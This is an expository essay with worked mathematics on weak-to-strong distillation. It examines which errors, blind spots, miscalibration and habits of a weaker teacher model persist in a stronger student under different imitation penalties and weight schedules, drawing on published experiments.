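# Which flaws of a weak teacher survive into a stronger student model

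## Weak teachers, strong students and kinds of flaw

Developers often train one AI model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. The teacher has usually been the larger and better model, and the aim has been to make a small, cheap copy of it. But a weak teacher can also help train a strong student, and the student can end up better than its teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, give two practical reasons to use a weak teacher. A company that has already put a small model through costly training can use it to speed up the training of a larger successor, and developers can combine the skills of several small specialist models in one larger generalist. In the experiments in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student improved even when all its teachers were weaker than it was.

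Park and colleagues point out that a weak teacher's behaviour mixes what it gained from its latest training with preferences left over from an earlier version of itself and habits that come from its limited capacity. A student that matches all of that behaviour takes on all three. The student may still overtake the teacher later, and then it is unclear which of the teacher's flaws it has kept.

### How one model learns from another

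A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible next step a probability, so a language model is a policy. A chess program that gives one move a probability of 70% and another 30% is also a policy.

A *label* is the answer that goes with a training example. A *hard label* names a single answer, such as "BMW" for a photograph of one. A *soft label* spreads probability over all the answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, use the BMW to show why the spread is useful. A good image classifier gives the photograph only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of a carrot. A student can learn from the ratio which things look alike,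 but soft labels also carry the teacher's mistakes in the same detail. Hinton et al. named training on soft labels *distillation*, and the word now covers any training in which a student matches a teacher's outputs or probabilities.

To match anything, training needs a number for the mismatch. The usual one is *cross-entropy*. If $q(a)$ is the probability the label gives to answer $a$ and $\pi(a)$ is the student's, then

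$$H(q,\pi) = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log \pi(a).$$

Suppose a teacher adding 1/2 and 1/3 gives a probability of 0.8 to the right answer, 5/6, and 0.2 to 2/5, which comes from adding the numerators and the denominators. The student gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The student's cross-entropy is about 0.001 against the hard label "5/6", which is close to perfect, but 1.38 against the teacher's soft label. Training on the soft label would therefore push this student towards the wrong answer.

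*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that cross-entropy with a soft label equals the teacher's *entropy* (how spread out its probabilities are) plus the forward KL. In the fractions example, 1.38 = 0.50 + 0.88. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount.

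The two directions weigh the same disagreement differently. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes forward KL as penalising a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher gives high probability. Reverse KL penalises the student for producing outputs the teacher gives low probability, and ignores the teacher's outputs that the student never produces. In the fractions example, forward KL is 0.88 and reverse KL is 0.22, so the forward penalty for leaving out the teacher's mistake is four times as large. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever teacher the experiment used. Still, both directions reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, including the probabilities of wrong answers.

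Either the teacher or the student can write the text used in training. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes it and the teacher scores each step. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, the teacher gives its probabilities for what should come next, even though the teacher's own solutions might never have contained that mistake.

*Reinforcement learning* does not require demonstrations. The model makes an attempt and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right, the update raises the probability of those two.

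### Where the weaker model comes in

In the simplest setup, the weak model is the only source of labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with weak language models standing in for humans who will one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The student nearly always outperformed its teacher. Since the student sees no true labels in this setup, its advantage must come from its earlier training on other data. Burns and colleagues measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, where the gap is the difference between the teacher's score and the score of an identical student trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the student trained on true labels scores 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap.

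A developer who has true labels, or a reward, can add the weak model as an *imitation term*. The student then has two goals at once, and an *imitation weight* sets how much the teacher counts. Hinton and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels and the cross-entropy with the true ones. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the term beside a reward:

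$$\text{loss} = \text{reinforcement-learning loss} + \lambda \times H(\text{teacher},\text{student}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the imitation weight, and their student finished 43% above its teacher's score. Now there is something that can contradict the teacher. Wherever the teacher is wrong, the two parts of the loss pull in different directions, and for as long as $\lambda$ stays above zero the student settles on some compromise.

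Finally, the weak model can act as a *judge*. It scores or compares the student's outputs, and the scores become the reward, so the student has nothing to copy. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) is an early example that uses AI feedback instead of human ratings. Its objective has an optional KL penalty, which keeps the student close to its own starting policy rather than to the judge's way of writing. The judge's weaknesses enter through the scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge that gets a question wrong cannot reward the right answer to it.

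### Five kinds of flaw in one maths tutor

Imagine a language model that works as a maths tutor. It solves school problems and says how sure it is of each answer.

The tutor occasionally drops a digit in a long multiplication, with no particular kind of problem triggering it. This is a *random error*, a mistake with no pattern that a student could learn from the input. The tutor also says that a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% is back where it began, when it is 4% lower. It makes this mistake on most questions of that form, so this is a *systematic error*, a regular mistake on a recognisable kind of input.

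The line between the two depends on the student. Suppose a teacher goes wrong mainly on questions above a certain length. A person reading its answers might see no pattern, but a student model could learn the connection with length quite easily.

The tutor almost never tries proof by contradiction, even on problems where that is the natural method. This is a *blind spot*, a good action the model almost never takes. The term also covers a kind of input that the model always misjudges, a sense that overlaps with systematic error. The missing method poses a different problem for training than the percentage mistake does, because the tutor's output contains plenty of wrong percentages to copy but hardly any proofs by contradiction to learn from.

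The tutor has two more flaws, which lie outside its answers. First, it states 95% confidence in every answer, but only 70% of its answers are right. *Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so the tutor is *miscalibrated* by 25 points. Second, it ends every solution, right or wrong, by recommending one publisher's textbook. This is a *disposition*, a standing tendency that may reflect a style, a preference or, at worst, an aim its developers would reject. A disposition need not affect the test score.

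### What it takes for a flaw to survive

A flaw of the teacher *survives* if the student still has it after surpassing the teacher's score, and has it more often than a *control student*, an identical student trained without the teacher.

The control is necessary because models share many mistakes without any teaching. Kim and colleagues compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors even more often, including pairs from different companies. So if a tutor and its student both fail the percentage question, the student may have learned the mistake from the tutor, or both may have learned it from similar training data.

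The control depends on how the weak model was used in training. If it supplied all the labels, the control is the same student trained on true labels. If training included an imitation term, the control is the same run with that term's weight set to zero. A weak judge is harder to remove because another source of reward has to replace it, and the comparison is then only as reliable as that replacement.

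In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to prefer owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a student on the numbers. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. In the control, students trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher showed no such shift, so the number format was not the cause.

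Researchers can also plant a flaw that students almost never show naturally. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. Before distillation, their students had made this error in at most one sample in 808, so almost any rise had to come from the training. One experiment also used a clean teacher. Training with either teacher removed the student's habit of running past the end of the list, but only the flawed teacher's student began to stop early. Neither study was designed for the student to overtake its teacher (Li and colleagues' teachers were the larger models), so both are evidence that a flaw passes to the student, but they don't show whether it lasts once the student is the better model.

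The flaw can also be hard to detect in the student. Greedy evaluation, a common way to test language models, takes the most probable token at every step. On one family of models, Li and colleagues found that it missed the inherited error, which appeared only when they sampled outputs according to the model's probabilities. This can happen because an error that a model makes in a fifth of its samples may never be its most likely output.

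### The argument from surpassing

There is a short argument that none of this should matter much once the student is ahead:

1. The student scores higher than the teacher.
2. A student that scores higher overrides the teacher where the teacher is wrong.
3. So the teacher's flaws are gone.

Premise 2 is partly right. A student can outscore its teacher only by correcting more of the teacher's errors than it adds of its own, so it must override the teacher in some cases where the teacher is wrong. But the conclusion holds only if the student does so in all such cases, or at least on every kind of error, and a higher score does not show that.

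In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the tutor gets 30 wrong. Of these errors, 20 are random and 10 are systematic, on a kind of percentage question it regularly gets wrong. The student corrects 18 of the random errors and none of the systematic ones, and adds 3 errors of its own. The table compares this student with an imaginary rival that has the same score and a control student that learned from true labels.

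| Questions answered wrongly | Teacher | Student | Rival | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 the teacher missed at random | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Of the 10 the teacher missed systematically | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Of the 70 the teacher got right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score out of 100 | 70 | 85 | 85 | 95 |

The student makes half as many errors as the teacher, but 10 of its remaining 15 are the teacher's systematic ones. These made up a third of the teacher's errors and make up two thirds of the student's. The rival has eliminated all of them, yet its score is the same as the student's. The performance gap recovered is also the same for both, since each has covered 15 of the 25 points between teacher and control.

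A student's score limits how many of the teacher's errors can survive. A student that scores 85 makes 15 errors, so at most 15 of the teacher's 30 can be among them. But all ten percentage errors could still survive at any score up to 90.

The 3 new errors are there for realism. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of openly available models. On a set of 500 programming problems, the older version solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair, and the newer one failed between 17 and 40 of those, even though the newer versions were better on average. This shows that a better model can fail where a weaker one succeeded, although these were successive releases and the paper does not claim that one taught the other.

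The score is even less useful for flaws that lie outside the answers. Suppose the student has fully picked up the tutor's habit of claiming to be 95% sure. Its calibration error still falls from 25 points to 10, but only because more of its answers are right. The textbook recommendation can also appear under all 100 solutions without lowering the score.

The control column links the errors on percentage questions to the tutor. An identical student without the tutor gets 1 of those 10 questions wrong, while the tutor's student gets all 10 wrong, so the flaw has survived by the test above. If the control had also missed all 10, the student's errors would be the same, but there would be no reason to blame the tutor for them.

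## What an imitation term preserves: the mathematics

For a single choice with known rewards, an exact formula gives the best student policy and shows how much of the teacher remains in it. Suppose a teacher picks a bad action with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1. For the maths tutor's percentage question, the bad action could be answering "no change" and the good one answering "4% lower". The bad action earns a reward of 0 and the good one earns 1. A student trained on reward alone would ideally always take the good action, but adding an imitation term to the objective changes the ideal policy.

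The formulas assume that the task is one step long, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the student has enough capacity to represent any set of probabilities. Real training breaks all of these assumptions, and later parts of this section describe what changes as a result.

### Two penalties and their best policies

Let $q(a)$ be the teacher's probability for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the student's, and $r(a)$ the reward. One standard objective subtracts the reverse KL from the expected reward, with an imitation weight $b$:

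$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; b\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}.$$

In most of the literature $q$ is an earlier version of the student, called the reference policy. The mathematics is the same when $q$ is a weaker teacher. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{q(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) has a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives $r(a) = b\log(\pi^*(a)/q(a)) + b\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into $b\log Z - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part is a constant, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

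*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as a Bayesian update, with $q$ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the example at $b = 1$, the bad action has a weight of 0.9 and the good action has a weight of $0.1 \times 2.718 = 0.272$. Dividing by their sum gives the good action a probability of 0.23. At $b = 0.25$, the reward multiplies the good action's prior probability by 54.6, and its final probability rises to 0.86.

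Kickstarting, the method of Schmitt and colleagues, penalises the cross-entropy from teacher to student instead. With $w$ as the imitation weight, the student maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;+\; w\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a).$$

A small increase in $\pi(a)$ improves this objective at the rate $r(a) + w\,q(a)/\pi(a)$. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every action in use, because otherwise the student could gain by moving probability from one to another. If $v$ is the common rate, then

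$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{w\,q(a)}{v - r(a)},$$

and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes $v$. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived this formula while studying AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They showed that $v$ always lies between the largest value of $r(a) + w\,q(a)$ and the largest reward plus $w$, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) uses Newton's method for the same job. With only two actions, a quadratic equation is enough. At $w = 1$, $v$ is 1.316 and the good action gets $0.1/0.316 = 0.32$. At $w = 0.25$, $v$ is 1.032 and the good action gets 0.78.

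| Imitation weight | Good action, reverse-KL penalty | Good action, cross-entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 |

The student takes the good action more often under the cross-entropy penalty than under reverse KL at high weights, and less often at low weights. The difference comes from the size of each penalty for a student that always takes the good action. The reverse KL penalty is finite, at $b\log 10$, or about $2.3b$, while the cross-entropy penalty is infinite because the teacher sometimes takes the bad action. As the weight falls, the bad action's probability therefore shrinks exponentially in $1/b$ under reverse KL, but only in proportion to $w$ under cross-entropy (it is close to $0.9w$ once $w$ is small). A perfectly optimised student with $w = 0.1$ still makes the teacher's mistake about 9% of the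 time. Schmitt and colleagues intended the weight to reach zero during training, which removes this remaining error from the objective's optimum.

### How strong a preference the reward can overturn

Under the reverse-KL penalty, $Z$ cancels when one action's probability is divided by the other's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{good})}{\pi^*(\text{bad})} = \frac{q(\text{good})}{q(\text{bad})}\;e^{\Delta/b},$$

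where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. The student prefers the good action when this ratio is above one, which means

$$b < \frac{\Delta}{\log\big(q(\text{bad})/q(\text{good})\big)}.$$

The denominator is the teacher's *log-odds* for the bad action. Here it is $\log 9 = 2.197$, so $b$ must be below about 0.455.

The imitation term affects random and systematic errors very differently. Suppose the tutor drops a digit in 5% of its attempts at a multiplication and otherwise gets it right. The tutor already favors the right answer, so training doesn't have to reverse that preference, and even at $b = 1$ the best student drops the digit only 1.9% of the time. On the percentage question at $b = 1$, the same student still gives the tutor's wrong answer 77% of the time.

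The threshold on $b$ falls as the teacher becomes more confident in its mistake, but slowly, because it depends on a logarithm. If the teacher is wrong 99% of the time, $b$ must be below 0.22, and if it is wrong 999,999 times in a million, $b$ must be below 0.072. For the cross-entropy penalty with two actions, setting both probabilities to one half gives the condition $w < \Delta/\big(2(q(\text{bad}) - q(\text{good}))\big)$, which is 0.625 in the example. This threshold never falls below half the reward gap, however confident the teacher is.

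Passing the threshold only makes the good action more likely than the bad one. At $b = 0.4$, the student takes the good action 58% of the time. Greedy evaluation would therefore never show the mistake, but sampling would still produce it in 42% of answers.

### Actions the teacher never takes

The tutor almost never tries proof by contradiction. Suppose first that it never does, so that $q = 0$ for that action. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the best student never does either, whatever the values of $b$ and the reward, because the formula multiplies $e^{r/b}$ by zero. If the student ever used the action, the ratio $\pi/q$ would be infinite, and so would the penalty, which no finite reward could offset.

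Under the cross-entropy penalty, by contrast, an action with $q = 0$ drops out of the sum $\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a)$, so the student is penalized for using it only through the probability it takes away from the teacher's actions. Suppose the missing action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. If $w$ is below 1, the optimum has $v = 1$, the teacher's actions share a total probability of $w$, and the missing action gets the remaining $1 - w$, which is 0.75 at $w = 0.25$. If $w$ is 1 or more, the missing action stays at zero probability. More generally, when the teacher's actions all earn the same reward, the missing action enters exactly when $w$ is smaller than the reward gap. It never enters if the teacher already uses some action that earns as much.

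That is the optimum, and training still has to find it. Language models, like most modern policies, keep a score called a *logit* for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. For an action that the teacher never takes, the gradient of the combined objective with respect to its logit is

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r - w\big),$$

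where $\bar r$ is the student's current average reward. The bracket is positive at the start if the reward gap exceeds $w$, and it reaches zero when the action's probability is $1 - w$, which agrees with the optimum. But the factor $\pi(a)$ makes the push tiny while the student rarely takes the action. Practical training also estimates the reward part from samples. If the student never happens to try a proof by contradiction, the reward for one contributes nothing, while the imitation term goes on lowering its probability.

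A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a language model's blind spots are very small probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a positive probability can still be too small to be useful. If the teacher uses the right method once in a million attempts, the best student under a reverse-KL penalty with weight $b = 0.25$ uses it about once in 18,000. Under a cross-entropy penalty with the same weight, the best student uses it about three times in four. For a near-blind spot, the type of penalty can matter more than whether the teacher's probability is strictly zero.

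### Preferences between equally good answers

When two actions earn the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities simplifies. Under reverse KL the exponential factors are equal and cancel. Under cross-entropy both actions have the same denominator, $v - r$. In both cases

$$\frac{\pi^*(a_1)}{\pi^*(a_2)} = \frac{q(a_1)}{q(a_2)},$$

so the student keeps the teacher's odds exactly, at every imitation weight above zero. For reverse KL, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw the practical consequence that lowering the weight does nothing to help a rare answer against an equally rewarded common one.

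This affects which dispositions the student inherits. Suppose the tutor gets 70% of its answers right and recommends a particular textbook in 95% of its solutions, whether they are right or wrong. The reward depends only on correctness. With $b = 0.25$, the best student gets 99% of answers right but still recommends the textbook in 95% of its solutions. If the tutor always recommended the textbook, the student would too, under either penalty.

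A habit can become more or less common in the student if it is correlated with mistakes. If the tutor added the recommendation to half of its right solutions and all of its wrong ones, the tutor's overall rate would be 65%. As the student stopped giving wrong answers, the student's rate would fall towards 50%, the tutor's rate among right answers. A habit that was more common in right answers would increase for the same reason. In both cases, the student keeps the teacher's odds of showing the habit among right answers.

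Changing those odds requires a reward that treats the two answers differently. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate from the ratio formula that two answers become equally likely when the rarer one earns an extra reward of $b$ times the log of the teacher's odds. For odds of 19 to 1 and $b = 0.25$, that is $0.25 \times 2.94 = 0.74$, nearly as much as the reward for a right answer. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, adds such bonuses to good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. They designed it to restore variety, but the same calculation gives the extra reward needed to remove a teacher's habit, which gets smaller as $b$ falls.

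An *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability widely, also weakens the result. Schmitt and colleagues included one in their loss to encourage exploration. If the reverse-KL penalty and the entropy bonus have equal weight, the best policy uses the square root of the teacher's odds, so 19 to 1 becomes about 4.4 to 1.

### What happens once the imitation term is gone

It would be natural to expect a student trained on reward alone to forget a preference that the reward doesn't support. The basic reinforcement-learning update does the opposite when the preferred action is a good one. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the update for a one-step task as

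$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\theta(a)$ is the logit and $\eta$ the step size. The bracket is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which it beats the student's average. The factor $\pi(a)$ means that actions the student takes often get larger updates.

For two actions $i$ and $j$ with the same reward $r$, and for very small steps, the log of their odds changes at the rate

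$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \big(\pi(i) - \pi(j)\big)\,(r - \bar r).$$

If the two actions are better than average and $i$ is already ahead, the right-hand side is positive and the lead grows. If both are worse than average, the gap between them narrows. The gap between two good actions stays constant only if they are exactly tied, and any small disturbance breaks the tie. This is the equal-reward case of a theorem in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026).

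Suppose a student leaves the imitation phase giving right answers with the textbook recommendation 40% of the time, right answers without it 20% of the time, and wrong answers 40% of the time. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The sum of the three logits stays constant during training, and so does the difference between $e^{-\theta}$ for the two right answers. From these two facts we can calculate that when wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the student gives right answers with the recommendation 88% of the time and without it 11% of the time. The odds in favour of the recommendation have risen from 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, although both kinds of right answer earn the same reward. With either imitation term still in place, the odds at the optimum would be 2 to 1.

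Sinha and colleagues conclude that the odds grow exponentially until one outcome dominates. This assumes that the advantage stays constant. In the example, the advantage of a right answer shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the odds keep growing without limit, but ever more slowly. The paper's experiments still show strong concentration. In a grid world with four equally rewarding regions, a policy trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, put most of its probability on one region, even though the training included an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by how often the policy reached that outcome restored all four regions.

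A control student trained only on reward from the start would widen its own initial preference in the same way. The teacher's lasting influence is on which of two equally good actions is ahead when the imitation term ends. The convergence proof by Mei and colleagues does not rule this out, because when several actions are optimal, it shows only that their total probability approaches one, not how that probability is divided among them.

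When the teacher favours an action that really is worse, the exact update eventually corrects that preference, but it can take a long time. Mei and colleagues tried three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, it took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. After the swap, the best action starts with a larger advantage than the second-best (0.85 against 0.75) but only a fifth of the probability, so the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast. A student whose teacher favoured a decent but inferior method could spend most of its training on that method, and a developer who stopped early would mistake it for the student's final choice.

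A teacher can also be used without making it a target. Park and colleagues enlarge the part of the student's own reward gradient that lies along the direction the teacher moved in its latest training. The enlarged gradient is zero only where the original was zero, so the teacher's preference for a wrong answer does not shift the optimum. But the gradient is also zero at any mixture of equally good answers, so the teacher's guidance could still affect which mixture the student reaches.

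### Shared parameters and limited capacity

The formulas so far treat each action's probability as something the student can set independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for everything, so an update to one answer moves others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this with a *coupling kernel*. For two complete answers $i$ and $j$, it is the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities:

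$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta \log\pi(i)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(j).$$

A small update on answer $j$ with advantage $A_j$ changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by approximately $\eta A_j K_{ij}$. If the kernel $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding answer $j$ also makes answer $i$ more likely. On a set of competition-style maths problems, Huang and colleagues found that solutions using the same method were much more strongly coupled than solutions using different methods, which had weak or negative coupling.

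So a preference that doesn't affect reward on one question may still affect it on others. If an algebraic method earns more reward on other problems, it can become more common on a problem where geometry works equally well. The student may then drift from the teacher's odds, in a direction that depends on the rest of the training data. This coupling between questions could also help remove a flaw, since a correction on one percentage question should carry over to others that the network handles in the same way.

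In five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty, Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then drop abruptly, which the formulas for equal rewards would not predict. They trace the drop to the model's concentration on a single solution method. The ratio formula is part of their explanation, since a large enough reward gap relative to the weight drives nearly all the probability to one method. The rest depends on how updates spread between coupled answers.

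Limited capacity causes a separate problem, which gets worse as the imitation weight $b$ shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the exact optimum and must use the best policy it can represent. Suppose one such policy is right 98% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.3 from the teacher, while another is right 99% of the time with a divergence of 0.8. The objective prefers the second policy when $0.01 > 0.5b$, or $b < 0.02$. For small enough $b$, it prefers any gain in accuracy, however much of the teacher's variety is lost. A developer who lowers the weight to remove the teacher's errors may therefore also lose harmless or useful alternatives.

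### Longer tasks

A solution to a maths problem is a long sequence of choices. For the reverse-KL penalty, *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the same exponential formula applies to whole sequences, with $q$ as the teacher's probability of the complete sequence and $r$ as the total reward. At the optimum, the student's odds between two complete solutions with the same total reward therefore still match the teacher's.

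A correction is much harder when it needs several unusual steps. Suppose the good solution requires ten steps in a row that the teacher takes with probability 0.1 each, and the only reward is 1 at the end. The teacher produces the whole solution once in ten billion attempts. For the student to produce it more often than everything else combined, $b$ must be below 0.043, less than a tenth of the one-step threshold. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) writes the objective with a KL penalty at every step, so the student incurs penalties for ten departures from the teacher but receives only one reward. If every correct step earned its own reward of 1, regardless of what happened at the other steps, the student would take the right step more often than not at each point once $b$ was below 0.455. It would get all ten right more often than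 not once $b$ was below about 0.207.

Removing the penalty does not guarantee a quick recovery. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes multi-step tasks in which the exact softmax update needs exponential time or longer to make substantial progress, typically because the best action's probability is close to zero. Mei and colleagues' convergence guarantee for such tasks also assumes that training can start from every possible situation. In their example, the model never corrects its wrong action in a situation that does not come up in training.

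The teacher can also mislead a student about the value of a decision. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies tasks made of linked decisions, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence word by word. Its algorithm lets the student make the early decisions, tries each option at some point in the sequence, and then has a policy complete the rest to measure the final loss. If the teacher always completes the sequence, a good option that the teacher can't follow up looks bad. For example, an opening move towards a proof by contradiction has little value if the tutor, who doesn't know that method, has to finish the proof.

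Chang and colleagues compared three ways of completing the sentence, with teachers of different quality. The table shows the percentage of words that the student linked to the right grammatical parent. The suboptimal teacher chose well only in obvious cases, and the bad teacher picked an arbitrary legal action every time.

| Who completes the sentence | Optimal teacher | Suboptimal teacher | Bad teacher |
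|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Teacher or student, at random | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Student | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

Having the teacher complete everything worked slightly better than the other choices when the teacher was optimal, but far worse than them when the teacher was bad. With a random mixture, the student did nearly as well under a bad teacher as under an optimal one.

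For the mixed method, Chang and colleagues bound a weighted sum of how far the student falls short of the teacher and how much it could still gain by changing single decisions. A student that only matches its teacher must therefore have little to gain from changing single decisions. If the student is far better than the teacher, the first term is strongly negative, so the second can be large. This matters for the argument from surpassing because the guarantee allows a student to beat its teacher by a wide margin while still making mistakes that changing one decision would fix. Fixing them one decision at a time can also be slow. Chang and colleagues construct a task of $T$ steps in which any method that works this way needs on the order of $2^T$ updates.

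## What happens as the imitation weight changes

Real training rarely runs long enough to reach the optimum, so what a student keeps from its teacher depends on the size of the imitation weight, when the weight falls, and how much training remains afterwards. Most experiments on these effects report only a score, but a few also show something about particular flaws.

### Removing the teacher early or late

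Schmitt and colleagues tried several schedules for the imitation weight in their 2018 work on kickstarting. They trained agents on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment where agents might navigate mazes, collect food or tag opponents with a laser. An agent's overall score is its average over the 30 tasks, with each task's score capped at 100, the level of human performance. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of experience. The student was a much larger network that scored 51.9 when trained on reward alone for the same number of frames.

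The table shows what happened when the large network also imitated the small one. "Total imitation" is the average weight multiplied by the number of frames, in billions, for which the weight was above zero.

| Imitation weight | Total imitation | Score at 1 billion frames | Score at 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward only) | 0 | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 0.5 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
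| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion | 1 | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion | 1 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion | 2 | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion | 2 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion | 4 | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Constant at 1 | 10 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 20 | 39.6 | 40.8 |

After 1 billion frames, the eight imitating students all scored at least eight points above the student that had only the reward, but they were within about two points of each other, so a developer could not have told the schedules apart by score. By 10 billion frames, their scores spanned 20 points, and the final score was closely related to total imitation. The two schedules with a total of 1 finished 0.3 points apart, and doubling the total to 2 lowered the score by at least 7 points. Each row is a single result (the average of the best three agents in a group that trained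 together), so gaps of a point or two could be noise.

With a constant weight of 1, the student ended only 1.5 points above its teacher and more than 10 points below what the same network achieved without a teacher. This is roughly what the formulas for a constant weight predict.

The slowest of the falling schedules gave a more surprising result. The student finished slightly below the one that never had a teacher, even though the imitation weight was zero for the last 6 billion frames. Lost time probably explains most of this. The large network needed 3.26 billion frames to reach a score of 40 on reward alone, but only about 1 billion with imitation. That head start helps a lot if the student can use it straight away. But if imitation holds the student near 40 until 4 billion frames have passed, the reward-only network has already overtaken it.

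The student may also have become harder to improve. Over billions of frames of imitation, a student learns to avoid whatever its teacher avoids, and reward-only training is slow to correct a student that rarely tries the better action. Schmitt and colleagues did not test this, and the final deficit of only 1.6 points is better evidence that late removal wasted the teacher's help than that it did lasting damage.

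Schmitt and colleagues also set the weight automatically with *population-based training*, which runs many agents in parallel, copies the settings of the better ones and makes small random changes to them. This method lowered the weight almost to zero by 2 billion frames, and the student reached 56.9, a little below the best schedules set by hand.

In another experiment, each task had its own teacher, and one teacher had failed to learn its task, a game of laser tag against a single opponent in which rewards are rare. Population-based training quickly cut this teacher's weight to zero, and the student mastered the game, apparently by using what it had learned from the teacher for a version with three opponents. So the teacher's failure did not pass to the student. But giving each teacher its own weight barely improved the average score over 30 tasks compared with one shared weight, so such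 an average is a poor way to tell whether a student has inherited a teacher's failure on one task.

### Switching the teacher off when it conflicts with the reward

A schedule sets the imitation weight only by how much training has passed, although a teacher may be useful in one situation and harmful in the next. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, instead decide at every update whether to use the imitation term. Their method computes the gradients of the reward objective and the imitation term separately. It adds them if the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, and otherwise uses only the reward gradient.

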